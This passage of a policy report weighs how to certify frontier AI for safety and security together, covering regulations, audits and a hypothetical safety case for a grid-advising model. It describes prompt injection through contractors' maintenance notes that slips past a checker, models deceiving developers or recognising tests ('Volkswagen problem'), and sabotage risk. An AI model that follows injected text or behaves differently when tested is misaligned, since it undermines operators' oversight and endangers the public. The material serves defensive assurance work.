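None of these deadlines requires a joint analysis of safety and security. An auditor who monitors "model safety" might examine whether attackers can hijack an agent, or might leave that to the company's security staff. The auditor can report a problem but has no legal power to stop a release. That could change, since Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering whether to make the framework binding.

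The administration had already addressed security in an executive order in June 2026. EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026) describes plans to work with companies to harden government and private computer systems and protect American intellectual property from theft. These plans mostly concern security in the ordinary sense, whereas the December deadlines concern safety.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework covers safety and security in one document. It lists them as separate characteristics of trustworthy AI, according to *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models*. A company can use the framework to organise both kinds of work, but nobody has to approve the result.

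### A change of name in Britain

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks, or commit fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

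"Security" in the institute's new name mostly means protecting the public from people who misuse AI. This is broader than its meaning in industrial standards, which is protecting a system from interference. The institute also still studies whether people could lose control of AI systems, which an engineer might regard as a safety problem.

The institute's researchers therefore examine both accidental and adversarial failure, including by trying to defeat the safeguards on companies' models before release. They depend on the companies for early access and cannot stop a developer from releasing a model after a poor result, although their findings may persuade the developer to repair the safeguards first.

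### Developers' own frameworks

The leading developers' frameworks typically begin with a dangerous capability, then set safeguards against both misuse and theft. For example, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it could not rule out that the model would significantly help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. It therefore activated one set of measures that made it harder for users to get such help and another that made the model's weights harder to steal.

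Safety and security measures depend on each other. As a hypothetical example, suppose that a model's safeguards block 99% of dangerous requests and that thieves have a 5% chance of stealing its weights each year. Blocking 99.9% of dangerous requests would greatly reduce misuse through the developer's own service, but it would not stop a thief from removing the safeguards. A company that assessed safety and security separately could spend heavily on the one that was already stronger.

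The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework covers safeguards against malicious users, safeguards against a misaligned model, and security controls. An internal group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, and the company's leaders decide whether to release the model. Google DeepMind's framework also distinguishes measures for safe deployment from measures against theft. The safety and security analyses are linked in that one finding about a capability triggers both kinds of protection, but neither framework requires a risk model that combines faults and attacks.

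The weakness of these frameworks is that the same company writes the rules, can change them, judges the evidence and gains from the release. The 2025 version of OpenAI's framework allows the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, subject to conditions such as announcing the change publicly. California's law now limits this freedom slightly by requiring large developers to publish any material change to their frameworks, with reasons, within 30 days.

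| Rules | Relation between safety and security | Who checks | Power to refuse approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| TR 5469, TS 22440 and draft IEC 61508 | Linked analyses | Independent assessors, where someone requires them | Certificate only |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Shared article, but the evidence can be separate | The provider, or a notified body for some products | Yes, where a notified body is involved |
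| EU AI Act, Article 55, and the code | Linked analyses and one decision by the developer | The developer, often with outside evaluators, and the Commission | No, but the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |
| California SB 53 | One framework, with no method specified | The developer, with reports to the state | No |
| New York RAISE Act | One framework, with no method specified | The developer, with a state oversight office | No |
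| FDA rules for AI-enabled devices | Linked analyses and a single decision | The FDA | Yes |
| White House accord | No joint analysis among the announced deadlines | An internal team and an outside auditor | No |
| UK AI Security Institute | Tests and research on both | The institute, with the developer's agreement | No |
| Developers' frameworks | Linked safeguards | Mainly the developer | Only by the developer itself |

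A company that added a frontier model to its medical pump would need the FDA's authorisation before selling the pump, but the model's developer could release the same model to hundreds of millions of people without anyone's authorisation.

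## Should frontier AI be certified for safety and security together?

A regulator could reasonably certify a system that uses a frontier model for a stated purpose, with a single decision covering both safety and security. Certifying the model by itself is harder to justify, because nobody can list everything people will do with it and testers can't yet establish a reliable upper limit on how often attacks will succeed. But a regulator still can't ignore the model, because someone could steal it before any certified system exists.

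### One certificate for a model

One body could examine a model for both accidental and adversarial failure and refuse a certificate on either ground. No published proposal seems to call for exactly this, so the case for it here is this report's own. Public debate came closest in May 2026, when Politico reported that the Trump administration was considering an order that could require companies to get a government "green light" before releasing advanced models. The order that followed was less aggressive, according to the Miami Herald. Built In's *Trump's AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained* says the order sets up voluntary reviews and explicitly creates no licensing or approval requirement.

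The main attraction of a joint certificate is that one model can be built into thousands of products, which all inherit its flaws. Few of the companies that buy access to the model have the staff or the permission to look for those flaws, and one thorough examination would cost less than a thousand poor ones. If someone stole the weights, the whole joint certificate would come under review, whereas a separate safety certificate might stay valid, as a SIL certificate can after researchers find a security flaw.

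It is hard to say what such a certificate would mean, though, since the same model might help with homework or advise a power station. Probably no frontier model would earn a certificate that covered the worst use anyone could find. A model could pass a fixed list of tests and still fail badly in an untested use.

### Separate assessments and one decision

A safety team and a security team could instead assess the model separately, exchange findings at set points, and send both assessments to an authority that could refuse its release. This option was also put together for this report, by combining the linked analyses that Johnson and Kelly recommend with the FDA's power to reject a medical device. Neither Johnson and Kelly nor the FDA proposed it for frontier models. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest something fairly close, a set of linked assurance cases that show how security affects safety,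 but they are writing about whole systems.

This arrangement is easier to update than a merged analysis. It also makes somebody responsible for problems that arise between safety and security, such as when diverting suspicious requests made Claude Fable 5.1 easier for outsiders to hijack.

US policy doesn't require such a link between safety and security. The September White House accord includes protections against unintended access to systems, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), but an auditor could check those protections without considering whether a break-in would invalidate a safety result.

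Certifying safety and security in a single decision would need a new law, since no authority can currently refuse a frontier model's release. A general model's open-ended uses would also weaken the link between safety and security work, because the safety team would have few specific hazards to pass on to the security team.

### Safe AI or safe use of AI?

Certifying only a deployed system in a stated use would avoid that problem. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) advocate this option in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, where they want regulation to target the deployed system and its setting. They distinguish "safe AI", which means making the model itself trustworthy, from the "safe use of AI", which means building a system that stays safe even when the model is wrong. They consider it intractable to align opaque models, that is, to make them reliably behave as intended.

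They argue that engineers can identify a system's hazards only when they know where it will work and what it will do there, and that these hazards determine how often it may fail. Since nobody can show that a large model fails rarely enough, engineers should treat it as an untrusted component. A guard might check each output before anyone acts on it, or a second system of a different design might do the model's job so that their outputs can be compared. The evidence for safety then depends mostly on the guard, which is sometimes simple enough to test thoroughly.

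Aviation gives this view some support. In their earlier paper, Bloomfield and Rushby report that no modern aircraft accident has come from a failure to check that a system met its safety requirements. They attribute the accidents to mistaken requirements, as with the Boeing 737 MAX, whose designers did not deal with the hazard of a single faulty sensor. Certifying the software alone could have missed that hazard. But the pattern may not hold for AI. Aircraft software reliably meets its specification, while a language model has no complete specification, so more AI accidents may begin in the model itself.

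The argument works well for a system that schedules lorries, but less well for a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that some harms come from a model's capabilities rather than from a failure, as when it explains how to make a biological weapon. A developer can still put a guard around a chatbot, such as Anthropic's classifiers, but the guard has to detect dangerous chemistry questions, which may take nearly as much knowledge as answering them. A regulator could treat the chat service as the deployed system and certify it against a short list of severe harms, but the certificate would cover little of what people do with the service.

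Theft is a bigger gap in the argument, because a power company's certificate would cover only the checks around its own copy of the model, and a thief's copy would have no checks. The weights could also be stolen months before the first customer builds anything with the model. Safe use of AI therefore depends on a separate duty for the developer to protect the weights from the time of training. A regulator could impose this duty without certifying how the model behaves. The duty would not help if the developer publishes the weights, because anyone could then run the model without checks.

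Bloomfield and Rushby also treat human-level AI as remote and warn against concentrating on existential risks. They made that judgement in October 2025, and it looks weaker after another year of rapid progress. Their case for guards doesn't depend on it, but a more capable model would be harder to guard.

### Auditing before certifying

Another group of researchers wants outside experts to audit the companies that build the models. Kahn (2026) reported in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* that Miles Brundage had founded AVERI, an institute to promote such audits. Alongside the launch, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) proposed in *Frontier AI Auditing* that auditors use confidential information to check companies' safety and security claims. The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, information security,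 and social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots.

The proposal makes the company the main subject of the audit, because a correct finding about one model can mislead people about the rest of the company. An auditor might examine a well-protected public chatbot while the company's staff use a more dangerous model internally. Or a company might secure its public service but leave the storage for its model weights exposed. Brundage and colleagues note that thieves have taken AI research from at least two frontier companies.

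They define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much an auditor can verify:

| Level | Length | Access | What the auditor can hope to detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Typically a few weeks | Several versions of one system, with limited internal information | Some honest errors |
| AAL-2 | Months | Some of the model's internals, internal safety documents and staff interviews | More errors, including some in company practice |
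| AAL-3 | Several years | All models in full, with authority to examine any concern | Subtle errors and some deception |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | A full understanding of systems, hardware and governance | Active deception by the company |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They say AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. Among the first AAL-1 audits, they count a review by the independent evaluator METR of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk.

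They present auditing as a lasting institution and warn that one-off, static certification is not enough. They don't argue that certification should wait until methods mature, so that version of the option is hypothetical. The best reason to wait is that certifying models with poor tests could make passing those tests the industry's goal. An auditor can report test results without declaring the model safe, and several years of reports would give a standards committee evidence to use.

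The drawback is that an audit alone does not block a model's release. Stan points out that the auditors hired under the White House accord have no deadline, so a critical report could arrive long after a model's release. "Until methods mature" could also become a permanent excuse unless somebody defines maturity in advance. One possible test is whether two audit teams, working independently on the same model, find the same serious problems.

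A regulator could also combine these options by certifying the finished system and relying on an audit of the frontier model's developer for part of the evidence. Brundage and colleagues hold that an audit of a company that builds on a frontier model is fully credible only if someone has also audited the underlying model or system. Bloomfield and Rushby want those who build on AI components to have access to the evidence about those components.

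### Safety cases written too late

Whichever option a regulator chose, somebody would have to explain why the evidence supports the decision. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included safety cases, which are assurance cases about safety, in their frameworks. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), who come from the assurance field, criticise the research behind this approach in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. Their main complaint is that AI researchers have borrowed the name of the safety case but left out much of the method.

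In older industries, engineers start the safety case when they start the design, and the arguments influence what they build. Feakins and colleagues find that AI researchers mostly discuss cases written after training to justify a release. These cases tend to rely on testers having found no dangerous behaviour. Feakins and colleagues contrast this with aircraft engines, which are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout development. Tests, such as those for bird strikes, are only part of the argument that an engine is safe. For AI, the equivalent decisions include what to leave out of the training data and whether to adopt a design that makes the model's reasoning harder to read.

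Feakins and colleagues also criticize the arguments in safety cases. One published framework uses evidence to directly support the claim that a model poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, but doesn't explain why that evidence is enough. Without that explanation, a safety case can become "paper safety", a document that confirms a decision already made. They also note that safety cases and security cases have historically been separate, despite efforts to integrate them.

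This critique of published research doesn't test whether starting cases earlier would make models safer. The authors' example covers two hazardous events, a model deceiving its developers and a model helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It omits theft of the weights, although a thief could bypass many of the controls in the example. But the authors' point about timing is persuasive. A developer that considers the hazard before training can remove some of the dangerous data, instead of only trying to suppress the knowledge in a finished model.

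### A case for a model that advises grid operators

Suppose a company running a high-voltage grid wants a language model to advise its control room. The model reads measurements, weather forecasts and maintenance notes, then suggests which circuit breakers to open or close. A conventional program, the checker, calculates the effect of each suggestion and blocks any that would overload a line. Operators see the remaining suggestions and carry out those they agree with. The example and its figures are invented.

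The claim is that, in this control room over the coming year, the adviser's suggestions will cause serious power cuts at a rate of no more than one per 100 years. Bloomfield and Rushby would also want the case to state how confident the assessors are in the claim, for instance 95%.

The system boundary includes the model, the checker, their data, the operators, and the developer's servers that run the model. The adviser can't operate a breaker, but the operators may come to trust it too much, so they belong inside the boundary.

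**Safety branch.** The adviser makes 10,000 suggestions a year, of which 1 in 1,000 would cause a serious power cut. The checker misses 1 in 1,000 of these, and the operators carry out half of those it misses. The expected number of serious power cuts per year is

$$10{,}000 \times 0.001 \times 0.001 \times 0.5 = 0.005$$

or one in 200 years, which meets the claim. The team also has to consider that the checker might stop working without anyone noticing. MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, an essay by a former ExxonMobil engineer for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls this a hidden failure and compares it to a flat spare tyre. The grid company could look for it by giving the checker a few dangerous suggestions every week.

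The **security branch** requires that outsiders cannot alter the measurements, the checker or the model, use the adviser to reach the controls, or steer the adviser's suggestions through text they write. The last requirement is the hardest to meet, because contractors write the maintenance notes. The security team finds that a false or malicious note sometimes changes what the model suggests.

**A defeater that crosses between the branches.** The security team might consider this finding tolerable, since the checker blocks dangerous suggestions. But the safety team measured the checker's miss rate on accidental errors, and an attacker can look for an error that the checker always misses. Suppose the checker learns from the same notes which lines are under repair. A false note that a line is back in service could make a dangerous suggestion look safe to the model and the checker alike. If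 attackers manage this once in ten years, and operators again carry out half of the suggestions, the yearly figure becomes

$$0.005 + (0.1 \times 0.5) = 0.055$$

or about one serious power cut in 18 years. The safety claim has failed although every component works as designed.

The grid company could answer the defeater by having the checker read each line's status directly from the substations. The security team would then have to show that outsiders can't forge those readings, and the safety team would have to decide what the checker should do when readings are missing. The company should keep the defeater and its answer in the file, so that a later engineer who wants to simplify the data feeds can see why they are separate.

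**Evidence.** The adviser runs for six months without showing operators its suggestions, and engineers compare those suggestions with what the operators did. Operators also use the adviser in a simulator while tired or hurried. Testers attack it repeatedly and change their methods as they learn. Engineers also give the checker 3,000 dangerous suggestions. Blocking all of them would support a miss rate of at most 1 in 1,000, but only for errors like those in the sample. Bloomfield and Rushby ask for an explicit argument at this step that connects the measurements to the useful claim.

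**Events that void the approval.** The control room would stop using the adviser, pending a review, if any of these happened:

- The developer changes the model, its standing instructions or its filters.
- The grid company adds a data source or lets the adviser operate breakers.
- The checker misses a dangerous suggestion in its weekly test.
- Someone publishes a new attack that works on the model.
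- Someone steals the model's weights.

The theft matters even though the control room's own copy is unchanged, because attackers could practise on the stolen copy without risking detection. The security team's estimate of one success in ten years would no longer hold. Withdrawing approval is safe as long as operators stay in practice at working without the adviser.

### Which parts apply to the model alone?

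A developer could prepare some of this material once and give it to every customer:

| Part of the case | Reusable for the model | Specific to the grid company |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | How often the model follows injected instructions under a stated attack | The limit on power cuts |
| Boundary | The model version, filters and servers | The checker, data feeds and operators |
| Safety branch | Known weaknesses and a record of training decisions | The hazards, the checker and the operators' behaviour |
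| Security branch | Protection of the weights and updates | Protection of the notes, measurements and checker |
| Defeater | The finding that outside text can steer the model | Whether the checker relies on the same text |
| Evidence | Results of attacks by testers, and audit reports | The six-month trial and simulator sessions |
| Voiding events | New versions, thefts and newly discovered attacks | Changes to the grid or the adviser's role |

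A hospital or a bank could also use most of the middle column, which would save a lot of repeated work. This material describes how the model behaves and how the developer protects it. It isn't a safety certificate, because only the right-hand column connects the model's behaviour to harm.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes reusable templates for such claims, arguments and evidence. It also describes a registry of approved cases. If a developer reported that a model had been stolen, a regulator could use the registry to find every approved system that relies on it.

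### Thresholds, updates and trust

**There is no agreed level of acceptable risk for frontier AI.** According to the MIRI essay, the largest single risk that oil and gas companies routinely accept is very roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance of one death a year. NASA accepts a 1 in 270 chance of losing the crew on a mission. To the author's knowledge, no major AI company has published a comparable estimate of the risk remaining after its safeguards. Anthropic describes its misalignment risk as "low rather than very low", which can't be compared with the oil and gas figure.

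For a system like the grid adviser, the reply is fairly strong. The grid company already records power cuts, and a regulator can require that the adviser not make them more frequent. The reply is weaker for a general-purpose model. Feakins and colleagues point to the British principle of making risks "as low as reasonably practicable", under which a company must keep reducing a risk until the cost of reducing it further is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. But they note that the severity of an existential catastrophe would appear infinite, which makes that comparison very hard. Britain developed its limits for nuclear risk through a public inquiry, and frontier AI may need a similar process. Meanwhile, a regulator could require each developer to state the risk it is accepting and explain why.

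**Models change faster than assessors can review them.** If a review takes three months and the developer updates the model every month, each version will be replaced before it can be certified. Lee and colleagues warn that a supplier may change a model in ways the company using it cannot control. Contracts can help by fixing the version and requiring notice of changes. Linked assessments can also limit the work, because a new filter need not require assessors to revisit their study of how operators behave.

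AI systems could also be retested regularly. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes a new service that pairs an established examination of a company's controls with a certificate for AI agents and retests the agents every quarter. A model that changed weekly would still go through about 13 versions between tests. For critical uses, it would be safer to keep an older version until someone has assessed the new one, unless the older version has a security flaw that must be fixed sooner.

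**A certificate could reassure people too much.** Certified industrial controllers have had built-in passwords, and buyers of AI could likewise misunderstand what a certificate covers. The new assurance levels could add to the confusion, because AAL-2 looks like SIL 2 but describes how thoroughly an auditor checked a company. An auditor could complete an AAL-2 audit and conclude that the company's safeguards are terrible. A company could also deceive its auditor. Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discuss this as the "Volkswagen problem", after the carmaker whose software recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them.

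A certificate should therefore state on its first page the system, version, use and assumed attacker, and anything the assessor did not examine. That would help careful buyers more than the general public. A regulator could do more by making the certificate lapse automatically when an assumption fails, as Brundage and colleagues recommend for audit findings.

**The auditors may be captured or underqualified.** Desai points out that the White House accord doesn't define who may carry out an assessment or what independence requires. Desai runs a company that sells AI assurance and would gain from rules that favour accredited firms, but the accord does omit these definitions, so a company could hire the firm that helped design its safeguards. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) reports that companies are already unsure which firms to hire to check their compliance.

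Supporters of auditing also have conflicts of interest. AVERI's funders include an AI insurance company and employees of leading AI companies, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. Staff of the same insurer and of organisations that evaluate models helped write the audit proposal. It recommends disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers, and a public-interest body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. These measures would help, though Brundage and colleagues admit that financial auditing still struggles with conflicts of interest after similar reforms. Having a regulator collect audit fees and pay auditors it chooses would address the problem more directly. Teams could combine specialists when no single firm has enough expertise.

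**Secrecy makes outside checking difficult.** A full assurance case for the grid adviser would show an attacker which false note might deceive the checker. Developers also have legitimate reasons to protect their training methods. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors read the most sensitive material on the company's premises, give full reports to its board and sometimes to regulators, and publish a shortened version.

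The public would still have to trust the people who had seen the unpublished material. A regulator could give the public more reason to trust them by having a second auditor repeat a sample of the confidential work. It could also publish how often the two auditors disagreed, which would help attackers very little.
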